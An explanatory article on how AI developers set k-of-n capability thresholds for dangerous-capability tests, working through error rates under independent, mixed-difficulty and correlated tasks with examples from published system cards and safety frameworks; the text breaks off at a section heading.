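# Setting Capability Thresholds When Test Tasks Are Correlated

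## Rules that count passed tasks, and how they go wrong

A dangerous-capability test checks whether an AI model can do something that would help cause large-scale harm, such as planning the production of a biological weapon or breaking into well-protected computers. Leading AI companies run these tests before they release a model. Some tests are plain question sets. Others give the model a long assignment and software tools, and the most expensive ones compare how people do on a task with and without the model's help. Testers often use a version of the model without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, because refusals would hide what the model can do.

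The results help a company judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the company has committed to act, usually by applying safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a report published alongside the models, lists the protections for the company's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons. They include classifiers that screen conversations as they happen, controls on who may bypass the screening, rewards for outsiders who find ways around it, and security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). A company can also hold a model back. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model at its "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, the requirement to reduce risks begins during development.

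In many tests, the model attempts n tasks, and the developer flags it, meaning they declare the threshold reached, if it passes at least k of them. This is a k-of-n rule. Licensing exams use the same kind of rule. For example, one British medical exam requires candidates to pass at least 10 of 16 stations.

Such a rule can go wrong in two ways. It can miss a model that has the dangerous capability but falls short of the cut, or raise a false alarm about a model that lacks the capability but reaches the cut, perhaps through a few lucky passes. False alarms cost money and get in the way of legitimate users. Anthropic, for example, concedes that the cybersecurity classifiers on Fable 5.1 will block some harmless requests, and accepts this in exchange for a wider safety margin. A licensing examiner worries most about unfit candidates who pass, but here a pass raises the alarm, so the worse error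 is usually a miss, which leads to a dangerous model being released with ordinary safeguards.

### Four rules from one system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 shows these rules in use and prints many of the thresholds next to the scores. In May 2025 Anthropic sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and its previous models had run under ASL-2. A model needed ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Most of the tests were "rule-out" tests. A model that fails one is too weak to be dangerous at that level, but passing only means that the test can't rule out the danger.

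Biosecurity staff at the consulting firm Deloitte wrote one battery of 33 questions about biological weapons. Anthropic had collected answers from people at several levels of training, up to doctorates in the field. External experts graded the model's answers by hand, using a rubric for each question. The threshold was to match or beat the expert answers on more than 80% of the questions, or at least 27 of 33. Opus 4 beat them on 17. Two earlier Claude models had beaten them on 18, but Anthropic put little weight on differences of this size because it considered the hand grading unreliable.

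The software test used 42 real bug reports from public Python projects, each of which would take a software engineer more than an hour to fix. A model reached the threshold if it solved more than half of them, averaged over ten runs. Opus 4 averaged 16.6, below the threshold. The test was meant to indicate whether a model could reliably complete most tasks that take an engineer two to eight hours, and its tasks were, if anything, easier than those. Failing it is therefore fairly good evidence that a model lacks the capability, though a pass would have been harder to interpret.

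For laboratory biology, Anthropic used four multiple-choice benchmarks from LAB-Bench, a public collection. They cover interpreting figures, understanding protocols, manipulating DNA sequences and planning molecular cloning. To reach the threshold, a model had to match or exceed the human baseline on all four. Opus 4 did so on three but fell well below the baseline on figures, so it did not reach the threshold.

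A three-of-four rule would have reversed that verdict on the same scores. The choice between the rules depends on an assumption about how weapons get made, which the scores can't test. Requiring all four makes sense if an attacker needs every one of the skills and can get each of them only from the model. If the attacker can read the figures unaided, a model that supplies the other three skills is already a concern.

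The last of the four rules is based on the opposite claim. The biosecurity group SecureBio built a test of whether a model can design DNA fragments that would assemble into a dangerous virus and evade the screening that gene-synthesis companies apply to orders. The testers tried ten target pathogens. A model reached the threshold if it fully succeeded on any one of them, with designs that evaded several screening methods, presumably because one dangerous virus is enough for a catastrophe. Opus 4 produced some designs that assembled and others that evaded screening, but none that did both.

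The cutoffs were 82%, just over 50%, 100% and 10% of the battery, and none of the four rules produced a flag. Anthropic still released Opus 4 under ASL-3 because of other evidence. In a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a bioweapon, the group with ordinary internet access averaged 25% on the grading rubric and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, a ratio of 2.53. Anthropic had set 2.8 as the highest ratio at which risk stayed acceptable, and it judged the result too close to that limit to rule the capability out. Outside experts who questioned the model at length also reported substantially increased risk in parts of the process. Anthropic said it had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold and was acting as a precaution. Sonnet 4, with a ratio of 1.70, stayed under ASL-2.

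Anthropic treated two other cutoffs in the same document differently. On a data-cleaning task from the evaluation organisation METR, the cutoff was success in 20% of repeated trials, and Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46, or 32.6%. On a set of virology questions with images, even the previous model had outscored the human experts. Anthropic declared both tests saturated, meaning that they had become too easy to separate one strong model from another, and said that the data-cleaning task could no longer be used to rule anything out. It is sensible to stop relying on a saturated test, but this means that when a model passes a cutoff, the main result can be that the cutoff is discounted.

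### How companies word thresholds now

Since then the companies have moved the decision further from the count. In its published history of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its thresholds and their consequences, Anthropic (2026) wrote on 10 February 2026 that it was becoming harder to rule out its threshold for automated AI research with confidence, and that doing so took "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later the company rewrote the whole policy as version 3.0 and introduced regular risk reports covering all its deployed models. *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes the new approach as putting less emphasis on binary rule-in and rule-out thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. The safety levels remain as names for sets of safeguards. Version 3.3, in force since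 26 May 2026, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

The September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1 shows the two thresholds that Anthropic now uses for chemical and biological weapons. Neither definition includes a number. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and deploy such weapons with catastrophic potential, which is close to the old ASL-3 wording. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can substitute for the scarce experts whose absence is the main obstacle to developing novel weapons. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities, though it concedes that full confidence is difficult. It judges that the model falls short of CB-2 because its original ideas are weak, its strategic judgement is poor, and it makes mistakes that only an expert would catch. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*,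 an outside assessment, points out that this verdict depends heavily on evaluations that need a great deal of human labour.

The card still uses counts and cut-off scores, but as "benchmarks of notable capability", which inform the judgement and do not decide it. The ten-pathogen test is still one of these benchmarks. In 2025, one success in ten was enough for a flag. The lower of two concern levels now requires a model to meet all five grading criteria for all ten pathogens on at least one method, and the higher level requires the same on every method. Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for one pathogen, which would be a flag under a one-of-ten rule but is far short of ten out of ten. The comparison is loose, because the 2025 version graded six criteria and the 2026 version grades five. The result made little practical difference, since the model already has the CB-1 safeguards. Anthropic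 also intends to drop the test, because it now doubts that a design with passing marks would work in a laboratory. If passes are that unreliable, a rule that raises a flag after a single pass is hard to defend.

In another case from the same card, a version of Mythos 5.1 without refusal training scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test looked saturated and used simulated people as targets.

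Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next pair of models on 9 November. Reviewing the accompanying card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the company that the new model had not reached CB-2, but complained that readers could not tell what score would have triggered it. He disagreed with the company about the AI research threshold, which does depend partly on a number. In the September card, one of the two grounds for finding that threshold uncrossed was that Anthropic saw no sustained doubling of the pace of its AI progress attributable to AI. By Mowshowitz's account, METR had just estimated the acceleration inside the company at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. Because that range includes 2, readers have to judge for themselves whether the pace has doubled.

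OpenAI's thresholds are also descriptions. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports that the company is treating its three new models as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and that none reaches High in AI self-improvement. The *Safety overview* (September 2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI explained this to mean that the model, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step direction. This description uses "many" where a counting rule would use the number k.

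Google DeepMind separates the definition of a dangerous capability from the alert threshold more clearly. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of April, defines "critical capability levels" in words, as the smallest set of abilities with which a model could contribute to severe harm, and adds "tracked capability levels" for lesser but still significant harm. Each critical level has an alert threshold below it, which may draw on test results, expert opinion and other information. The company intends a model to reach this threshold before it can reach the critical level between one full assessment and the next. When a model reaches the threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response, usually safeguards. If they find that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the response may include moving the alert threshold.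 On where to set the critical levels, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes the harm estimates behind its weapons scenarios as highly uncertain because historical data is lacking.

There is a case for judgement over counting. With Opus 4, judgement was more cautious, since the company added safeguards even though none of the four counts raised a flag. But Mowshowitz's complaint stands. A committee weighing evidence also has a miss rate and a false-alarm rate, and nobody can calculate them in advance, so it is hard to tell whether the committee does better than a rule would. It is at least possible to calculate these rates for a k-of-n rule. A threshold written in words also has to be applied to test results, and when those results are passes and failures, someone has to decide how many passes are too many.

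### Error rates when tasks are independent

The simplest case assumes that a model passes every task in the battery with the same success probability p, and that tasks are independent: once p is known, the result on one task tells nothing about the result on another. The number of passes then follows the binomial distribution, and the chance that the rule flags the model is

$$P(\text{flag}) = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j}\, p^{j} (1-p)^{n-j}.$$

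The product $p^{j}(1-p)^{n-j}$ is the probability of one particular pattern of j passes and n − j failures. The binomial coefficient in front counts the patterns with j passes, and the sum includes every number of passes j that meets the cut.

Suppose a rule flags any model that passes at least five of ten tasks. A harmless model, which lacks the dangerous capability but has a 0.3 probability of passing each task, is flagged 15.0% of the time. There are 252 ways to pass exactly five tasks, each with probability $0.3^5 \times 0.7^5$, or about 0.0004, so the model passes exactly five 10.3% of the time. It passes six or more another 4.7% of the time. A dangerous model with success probability 0.7 should pass seven tasks on average, but the rule misses it the 4.7% of the time that it passes four or fewer.

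Repeating the calculation for other values of p gives the flagging curve, which is the most compact description of what a counting rule does.

| Success probability | Chance of a flag (5 of 10) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2% |
| 0.2 | 3.3% |
| 0.3 | 15.0% |
| 0.4 | 36.7% |
| 0.5 | 62.3% |
| 0.6 | 83.4% |
| 0.7 | 95.3% |
| 0.8 | 99.4% |
| 0.9 | over 99.9% |

An ideal rule would flag every dangerous model and no harmless ones, so its curve would jump straight from 0% to 100%. The real curve rises gradually. It crosses 50% at a success probability of about 0.45, slightly below one half because a score of exactly five counts as a flag. Near that point, an increase of 0.01 in success probability raises the chance of a flag by about 2.6 percentage points.

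The curve cannot identify dangerous models without a separate decision about the borderline model, the hypothetical model just capable enough to count as dangerous. The error rates of 15.0% and 4.7% look tolerable partly because they are for models at 0.3 and 0.7, which are far apart. If the borderline is 0.5, the rule misses a borderline model 37.7% of the time, and a model at 0.4, now on the harmless side, sets off a false alarm 36.7% of the time. Every counting rule is close to guesswork for models near its midpoint. Developers tend to test each new model when it is only somewhat better than the last, so a release or two may well fall in that region.

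With a fixed battery, moving the cut shifts the whole curve sideways, so fewer misses always mean more false alarms. With the cut at four of ten, the dangerous model at 0.7 goes unflagged only 1.1% of the time, but the harmless one at 0.3 is flagged 35.0% of the time. At six of ten, the two original error rates swap, giving 4.7% false alarms and 15.0% misses.

Reducing both errors at once requires more tasks. With 40 tasks and the cut at 20, the false-alarm rate for the model at 0.3 falls to 0.6% and the miss rate for the model at 0.7 falls to 0.2%. Both rates fall because the expected number of passes grows in proportion to n, while the typical scatter around it, $\sqrt{np(1-p)}$, grows only with the square root of n. This is the usual argument for a long test, and it depends heavily on the tasks being independent.

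By the same formula, the four Opus 4 rules reach even odds of a flag at very different success probabilities. The probability is 0.80 for the 27-of-33 rule, almost exactly 0.50 for the software problems, and 0.07 for the rule requiring one success in ten. If each of the four biology benchmarks is treated as a single task, it is 0.84 under the rule Anthropic used and 0.61 under a three-of-four rule.

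Some of the error rates are uncomfortably high. The 27-of-33 rule would miss a model that truly matches or beats experts on 85% of questions of the relevant kind 22% of the time, even though that model is above the 80% threshold. It would also flag a model at 75% a quarter of the time. Still, luck on the questions doesn't put the actual verdict in doubt, because a model with a success probability of 17/33, the rate Opus 4 achieved, would reach 27 only about three times in ten thousand. The software result is also well below its threshold. Chance typically shifts an average over ten runs of 42 problems by about one problem, and 16.6 is more than four problems below the threshold.

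A rule that requires only one pass flags too many harmless models, while a rule that requires every pass misses too many capable ones. Suppose a harmless model has a 5% chance of passing undeservedly on each of ten targets, because the grader is lenient or the design got lucky. A one-of-ten rule flags it with probability $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or 40%. A ten-of-ten rule almost never flags a harmless model, but it has a 65% chance of missing a model that succeeds on each target 90% of the time. Between the 2025 and 2026 versions of the pathogen test, the per-target success rate at which a model has a 50% chance of being flagged rose from 0.07 to 0.93. Anthropic may have had good reason to distrust a single pass, but a much smaller change would have addressed that. If the 5% figure were right, requiring three passes out of ten would reduce the false alarm rate to about 1%.

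### When tasks differ in difficulty

Real batteries mix easy and hard tasks. If the model passes task i with its own probability $p_i$, and the tasks are still independent, the number of passes follows what statisticians call the Poisson-binomial distribution. The expected total is the sum of the $p_i$, just as before. The variance, the usual measure of scatter (the square of the typical deviation from the expected total), is

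$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i) \;=\; n\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) \;-\; \sum_i (p_i-\bar{p})^2,$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the average success probability. The first term on the right is the binomial variance for a battery of identical tasks. The second is never negative, so differences in difficulty can only make the total less variable. The intuition is that a task which the model almost always passes, or almost always fails, contributes hardly any luck.

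The effect can be large enough to matter. Suppose five of the ten tasks are easy and five are hard. The harmless model passes each easy task with probability 0.55 and each hard one with probability 0.05, so its average is still 0.3. The dangerous model passes them with probabilities 0.95 and 0.45, which average 0.7. With the cut still at five, the false-alarm rate drops from 15.0% to 10.5% and the miss rate from 4.7% to 1.6%.

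Mixed difficulty can reduce errors or increase them, depending on where the cut lies. It is certain to reduce false alarms or leave them unchanged when the cut is at least one task above the harmless model's expected total. The same is true of misses when the cut is no higher than the dangerous model's expected total. Both conditions hold here, since the harmless model's expected total is three and the dangerous model's is seven. Mixed difficulty reduces the scatter in a model's total, which helps when the expected total is on the correct side of the cut. A dangerous model whose expected total is well below the cut gets flagged only if it scores unusually high, and mixed difficulty makes that less likely.

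As an extreme case, suppose a model is certain to pass three tasks in a battery and certain to fail the other seven. It scores three every time, so the formula gives a variance of zero. A rule using this battery makes no random errors, but its verdict may still be quite wrong, because it depends entirely on how many tasks of each kind the designers happened to include.

Developers should be careful about relying on the smaller variance, because it describes only how the score would vary if the same model took the same battery again. They usually want to know how the model would do on tasks of this type in general, of which the battery is a sample. If the designers draw each task independently at random from a large pool of mixed difficulty, then before the draw every task has the same chance of ending in a pass, equal to the average over the pool. Because the draws are also independent, the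 total is exactly binomial, and its full binomial variance includes the variation from the choice of tasks.

The four biology benchmarks show the difference between rerunning the same tests and choosing new ones. Each contains many questions, so its score is fairly stable, and Opus 4 was well below the human baseline on the figures benchmark. Opus 4 would therefore very probably pass three of the four again if Anthropic reran them. With four other benchmarks of laboratory skill, it might have passed two, or all four, which would have raised a flag.

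## What correlation between tasks does to the error rates

If designers drew every task independently from a large pool, the number of passes would be exactly binomial. Few test batteries are built that way. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that developers generate test prompts from a modest number of templates, so a model's responses within one family of prompts resemble each other. Longer tasks encourage similar reuse, because a team that has spent weeks building a simulated company network will want to set more than one task in it. Results on different tasks are then correlated, which can change the error rates of a k-of-n rule several-fold.

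### Three sources of correlation

Much of the correlation between tasks in an ordinary table of test results comes from differences in ability. Stronger models pass more tasks, so across a mixed set of models a pass on one task predicts a pass on another. Without this correlation, a count of passes would carry no information about which models are dangerous. In the five-of-ten example, the harmless model has success probability 0.3 and the dangerous one 0.7. Pooling results from equal numbers of each would give a correlation of 0.16 between any two tasks. The rule's error rates would still be 15.0% and 4.7%, because the tasks are independent for each model taken separately.

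Local dependence is the correlation between tasks that remains among models of equal ability, and it is noise. Psychometricians, who study how to measure human abilities, usually start by assuming there is none. *Item Parameter Recovery for the Two-Parameter Testlet Model with Different Estimation Methods* (2018) gives the standard example of this assumption failing, in which answers to several questions about one reading passage stay correlated after ability is held constant. *Modeling Sequential Dependencies in Progressive Matrices* lists other causes in human exams. An examinee may run out of time, so that all the last questions count as failed. Several questions may draw on one narrow topic, or an early question may teach the examinee something that helps with a later one.

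In AI testing, the shared element might be a codebase, a tool or a grader, which Anthropic defines as logic that scores some aspect of a model's performance. A model that happens to be very familiar with one codebase will score higher on every task set there than its general ability would suggest. A grader that is too strict will lower a whole set of scores. If the testers run the same battery again, the score will be wrong in the same direction, because the codebase and the grader are the same.

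A fault that affects the whole run, such as a broken command-execution tool or a model's refusal to take part, can make every task fail at once. Fixing the setup and repeating the run often removes such a fault, which is a good reason to model it separately from local dependence.

A measure of local dependence has to exclude the effect of ability. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports an example in which language models judged the same answers repeatedly. Two of the models seemed to give far more correlated verdicts than the others when the analysis pooled correct and incorrect answers, but the difference vanished when it treated the two groups separately. A model that reliably accepts correct answers and rejects incorrect ones will look highly correlated in pooled data simply because it is accurate.

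Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that current AI systems systematically violate the assumption of independence at fixed ability. They add terms to the usual measurement model for question phrasing, settings such as the sampling temperature (which controls how random the output is), and context such as the system prompt. Phrasing differs from task to task, so its effects may partly cancel. Testers usually keep the settings and the system prompt the same throughout the battery, so a bad choice of either lowers all the results together.

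### The beta-binomial model

Suppose a model of fixed ability passes tasks of the relevant kind with probability p on average. Its success rate on a particular battery is q, which may be higher or lower than p because the tasks in that battery share features. Given q, the results on different tasks are independent. The beta-binomial model assumes that q varies from battery to battery according to a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1 depending on its two parameters, a and b.

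Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, derive the relevant formulas for repeated attempts at a single problem, and the algebra is the same for different tasks in a battery. The beta distribution has mean a/(a+b), which has to equal p, and variance p(1−p)/(a+b+1). Two tasks share nothing except q, so the covariance between their results is just the variance of q. Dividing that by p(1−p), the variance of a single pass-or-fail result, gives the task correlation:

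$$\rho = \frac{1}{a+b+1}.$$

Solving for the shape parameters gives

$$a = \frac{p(1-\rho)}{\rho}, \qquad b = \frac{(1-p)(1-\rho)}{\rho}.$$

With ρ = 0.2 and p = 0.3, for example, a is 1.2 and b is 2.8.

A theorem of the mathematician Bruno de Finetti gives a reason to assume a hidden shared rate. It shows that if the order of the tasks doesn't matter and the series could go on without limit, the results behave as if some rate q had been drawn first. The beta shape is the only extra assumption. *Modeling Sums of Exchangeable Binary Variables* (2020) traces the model to toxicology, where animals from one litter tend to react alike, and lists several rival models for correlated yes-or-no results.

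*Markov counting models for correlated binary responses* (2013) gives the probability of exactly j passes in a form that needs only multiplication. With α = ρ/(1−ρ),

$$P(j) = \binom{n}{j}\,\frac{\prod_{i=0}^{j-1}(p+i\alpha)\;\prod_{i=0}^{n-j-1}(1-p+i\alpha)}{\prod_{i=0}^{n-1}(1+i\alpha)}.$$

The probability that a model fails all ten tasks illustrates the formula. For ρ = 0.2, α is 0.25. A model with p = 0.3 fails the first task with probability 0.70. If it fails the first, it fails the second with probability (0.7 + 0.25)/(1 + 0.25), or 0.76, and if it fails both, it fails the third with probability 0.80. The probability keeps rising with each failure, reaching 0.91 for the tenth task, because each failure is evidence that this battery doesn't suit the model. Multiplying the ten probabilities gives a 16.6% chance of failing every task, compared with 2.8% if the tasks were independent.

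The expected number of passes is still np, whatever the correlation. The variance has two parts. Each of the n tasks contributes p(1−p), and each of the n(n−1) ordered pairs of different tasks contributes a covariance of ρp(1−p). The total is

$$np(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)\rho].$$

The bracket is what survey statisticians call the design effect. They use it when interviewing several members of one household tells them less than interviewing the same number of strangers would. Dividing n by it gives the effective number of tasks, the number of independent tasks that would estimate the success probability equally precisely:

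$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

Ten tasks with a correlation of 0.2 have a design effect of 2.8, so their effective number is only 3.6.

### Ten tasks with a correlation of 0.2

The correlation of 0.2 is an illustration. Measured correlations range from near zero across large benchmarks, in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025), to about 0.9 among questions built from the same rule, in *DiagnosticIQ* (2026). The table gives the error rates of three rules at 0.2. The success probability that counts as dangerous depends on how hard the tasks are, so each rule has its own pair of models.

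| Rule | Error | Independent tasks | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | False alarm, harmless model at 0.3 | 15.0% | 26.1% |
| 5 of 10 | Miss, dangerous model at 0.7 | 4.7% | 17.1% |
| 1 of 10 | False alarm, harmless model at 0.05 | 40.1% | 23.9% |
| 1 of 10 | Miss, dangerous model at 0.3 | 2.8% | 16.6% |
| 10 of 10 | False alarm, harmless model at 0.7 | 2.8% | 16.6% |
| 10 of 10 | Miss, dangerous model at 0.95 | 40.1% | 23.9% |

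Correlation raises both error rates of the five-of-ten rule, to 26.1% and 17.1%. Their average is 21.6%, which is how often a rule requiring two passes out of three independent tasks would make each error, so the ten correlated tasks do about as well as three independent ones. Correlation also flattens the flagging curve. Near the middle of the curve, an increase of 0.01 in success probability raises the chance of a flag by about 1.5 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 when the tasks are independent. Even a very weak model, with a success probability of 0.1, triggers the rule 4.9% of the time instead of 0.2%.

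Correlation between tasks leaves the expected number of passes unchanged but makes the actual number vary more. With a five-of-ten rule, this raises both error rates. The harmless model, which passes each task with probability 0.3, averages three passes and becomes more likely to reach five, while the dangerous model, at 0.7, averages seven and becomes more likely to fall below five. Under the extreme rules, one error rate falls while the other rises. With a one-of-ten rule, for example, a model avoids a flag only if it fails every task. Correlation makes that more likely for both models, so the harmless model is flagged less often and the dangerous model is missed more often.

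The exact condition depends on the flagging curve for independent tasks, which is S-shaped. Where the curve bends upward, averaging over a spread of values of q gives a higher chance of a flag than the value at the mean, and where it bends downward the average is lower. The bend changes direction at q = (k−1)/(n−1), so a little correlation raises the chance of a flag if the expected count np is below n(k−1)/(n−1) and lowers it if np is above that point. The point always lies between k−1 and k. It is 4.4 passes for the five-of-ten rule, zero for one of ten, and ten for ten of ten. A stronger correlation can shift the changeover slightly, but with ρ = 0.2 the two five-of-ten curves still cross at a success probability of about 0.44, almost exactly as the formula predicts. The one-of-ten rule has no changeover because, as Kaur notes about harmful outputs, any positive correlation raises the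 chance of seeing none. This is why the harmless model at 0.05 in the table gets fewer flags under that rule, even though its expected count is only 0.5.

A one-of-ten rule protects against misses less well than it seems to. People choose it because they expect a capable model to pass at least one task. If the tasks are independent, a model that passes each task 30% of the time would fail all ten, and so be missed, only 2.8% of the time. With ρ = 0.2, it would be missed about one time in six. Anthropic's ten-pathogen test could well have this problem, since a weakness in one step of the design process might spoil the designs for every target.

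Correlation also seems to weaken the earlier remedy for that test's false alarms, which was to require three passes instead of one. If the undeserved passes have a correlation of 0.2, perhaps because one lenient grader marks all ten targets, the false-alarm rate rises from about 1% to 6.6%. But correlation makes the stricter ten-of-ten rule miss a model with a 90% success probability less often, 43% of the time instead of 65%.

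The Deloitte battery shows how much the error rate can depend on ρ. If the questions were independent, a model with Opus 4's success rate would reach the cut by luck about 0.03% of the time. With a correlation of 0.2 among all 33 questions, it would do so about 13% of the time. There is no evidence that the correlation was that high, but if the human graders shared a tendency to be strict or lenient, that would have produced some correlation.

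#### Limits of the effective number

Kaur warns that putting the effective number into the binomial formula as if it were a real number of tasks gives only a rough approximation, because the effective number matches the variance of the count and nothing else. For a model with p = 0.3, the chance of failing every task is 16.6% under the beta-binomial model, but the approximation gives 28.0%, which is 0.7 raised to the power 3.57, the unrounded effective number. Both figures are above the 2.8% for independent tasks, so the approximation gets the direction of the effect right, but it is too inaccurate for setting a cut.

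A battery's effective number of tasks also depends on what it is used for. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, studied cutoffs estimated from grouped data and found that the same 1,000 rows of a document collection carried as much information as 217 independent rows when the cutoff was the median, and as 621 when it was the 95th percentile. The two numbers differ because they depend on whether members of a group tend to fall on the same side of the cutoff, which changes with where the cutoff is.

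#### The one-factor normal model

Statisticians often describe correlated results with normal distributions instead. In the one-factor normal model, each task has a hidden continuous score made up of a shared part, which is the same for every task in the battery, and a private part. The model passes if the hidden score exceeds a bar, whose height reflects the difficulty of the task. If the hidden scores have correlation r, and Φ and Φ₂ stand for the cumulative distributions of one normal variable and of a pair with correlation r, then the correlation between passes is

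$$\rho = \frac{\Phi_2(z,z;r)-p^2}{p(1-p)}, \qquad z=\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

The hidden correlation is always larger than the correlation between passes and failures, because reducing a continuous score to two categories discards information. In Noonan's calculations, a hidden correlation of 0.6 becomes a pass-fail correlation of 0.32 when 90% of results fall on one side of the cutoff, 0.27 at 95% and 0.18 at 99%. Using the hidden correlation as ρ in the beta-binomial formulas therefore overstates ρ, often by a factor of two or more.

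A hidden correlation of about 0.33 gives ρ = 0.2 at a success probability of 0.3 or 0.7. With that correlation, the five-of-ten rule has a false-alarm rate of 25.9% and a miss rate of 17.0%. The beta-binomial figures were 26.1% and 17.1%, so the choice of model hardly matters here. It matters more for very hard tasks, because at a success probability of 0.05 the same hidden correlation gives a ρ of only 0.11. If the normal model is the better description, correlation will distort the false-alarm rate of a one-of-ten rule less than it does in the table.

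### Why adding similar tasks stops helping

If tasks are independent and the threshold stays at half, increasing the number of tasks from 10 to 40 reduces the miss rate for the dangerous model at 0.7 from 4.7% to 0.2%. With ρ = 0.2, the same change raises the miss rate from 17.1% to 17.9%. The rate is 18.1% with 100 tasks and approaches 18.2% as more are added. The slight increase comes from ties. A score of exactly half counts as a flag, which helps catch a dangerous model in a short battery but makes almost no difference in a long one. For the same reason, the false-alarm rate for the harmless model at 0.3 falls from 26.1% with 10 tasks towards the same limit of 18.2%.

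Bay and Yearick show where such limits come from. As n grows, the effective number of tasks approaches 1/ρ, which is 5 here. Four tasks are equivalent to 2.5 independent tasks, ten to 3.6, and forty to 4.5. The tenth task adds only about 0.11 of an independent task. In a long battery, the share of tasks passed settles at q, the model's pass rate on this particular family of tasks, rather than at p, its ability. For example, a thousand tasks set in one codebase would show very precisely how well the model handles that codebase.

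The floor on the miss rate is then the probability that q lies below the cut. For p = 0.7 and ρ = 0.2, q has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\rho p(1-p)}$, about 0.20, so a cut at one half is only about one standard deviation below the mean. A normal approximation that Bay and Yearick use for majority votes puts the floor at 16.5%, and the beta distribution itself gives 18.2%. The floor falls quickly as the correlation decreases, to 3.5% at ρ = 0.05.

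The 18% of cases in which a dangerous model goes undetected because of a low q are real misses when the task family is only a stand-in for what people worry about, as it usually is. The designers chose the test network because they could build it, and it represents thousands of real networks on which the model might do better. A low q then reflects their choice of network. These cases aren't errors if the family is itself what people worry about, for example when the test network is a faithful copy of the system that an attacker would target. A model that passes fewer than half the tasks in such a family, however many it attempts, does lack the capability.

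Lowering the cut would reduce the floor on misses but raise the floor on false alarms, and no cut removes the overlap between the two models' values of q. Choosing a cut that caps misses is a separate problem.

### When tasks come in groups

The floor depends on the assumption that all tasks, including any the designers add, share the same source of correlation. Real batteries usually have less overlap. For example, five tasks may share one network and five others a different one, with little in common between the two sets.

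Exam statisticians use the word testlet for a bundle of questions with a common stimulus, such as a reading passage. Bradlow, Wainer and Wang (1998), in *A Bayesian Random Effects Model for Testlets*, extended the standard exam models to cover such bundles. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Novel and Highly Effective Bayesian Sampling Algorithm*, write the basic version as

$$P(\text{pass task } j) = \Phi\big[a_j(\theta - b_j + \eta_d)\big].$$

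Here θ is the examinee's ability, b_j is the difficulty of task j, and a_j describes how sharply the task separates strong examinees from weak ones. These a's and b's are unrelated to the shape parameters above. The term η_d is a random shift with mean zero that applies to every task in group d for this examinee, and its variance measures local dependence. If the variance is zero, the tasks in the group are independent at fixed ability. The model reduces to the one-factor normal model when there is a single group of equally difficult tasks.

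Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, use a version with a beta distribution instead of a normal one. The count within each group is then beta-binomial, and the groups are independent. The table uses this version to show how grouping affects the five-of-ten rule when ρ is 0.2 within each group and zero between groups.

| Structure of the ten tasks | Effective number | False alarm at 0.3 | Miss at 0.7 |
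|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 10 | 15.0% | 4.7% |
| Five pairs | 8.3 | 17.2% | 6.5% |
| Two groups of five | 5.6 | 22.0% | 11.0% |
| One group of ten | 3.6 | 26.1% | 17.1% |

Correlation within pairs of tasks does little harm, but correlation within two groups of five more than doubles the miss rate. Grouping makes a much larger difference in bigger batteries. Forty tasks in eight separate groups of five have a miss rate of 1.9%, compared with 17.9% for forty tasks that all share one source of correlation. Designers who can add thirty tasks should put them in new environments, even if that means adding fewer. The benefit disappears if the same flawed grader marks every group, because the grader makes results correlated across groups.

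Models that ignore the groups and treat tasks as independent overestimate how precisely a test measures a candidate. Wainer and Wang (2001) warn of this in *Using a New Statistical Model for Testlets to Score TOEFL*, which covers an English exam with shared reading and listening passages. In simulations by Bradlow and colleagues, the size of the overestimate depended on how much the testlet effects varied and how the test was divided up, the same two factors that determine the results in the table above. *A Model Evaluation When Associations Exists Across Testlets* adds that dependence between tasks may lead examiners to put more candidates in the wrong category.

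Bowyer and colleagues simulated AI benchmark results with a known success rate, computed error bars by several methods, and counted how often the bars contained the true rate. In small tests with clustered tasks, the usual formula based on the normal distribution performed badly, and so did a standard correction for clustered data. Of the methods they compared, only a Bayesian calculation that explicitly modelled the clusters worked at every sample size. Dangerous-capability batteries are often as small as the tests where the standard correction performed badly, so a developer can't rely on it to repair an analysis that ignored the clustering.

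### When the whole run fails

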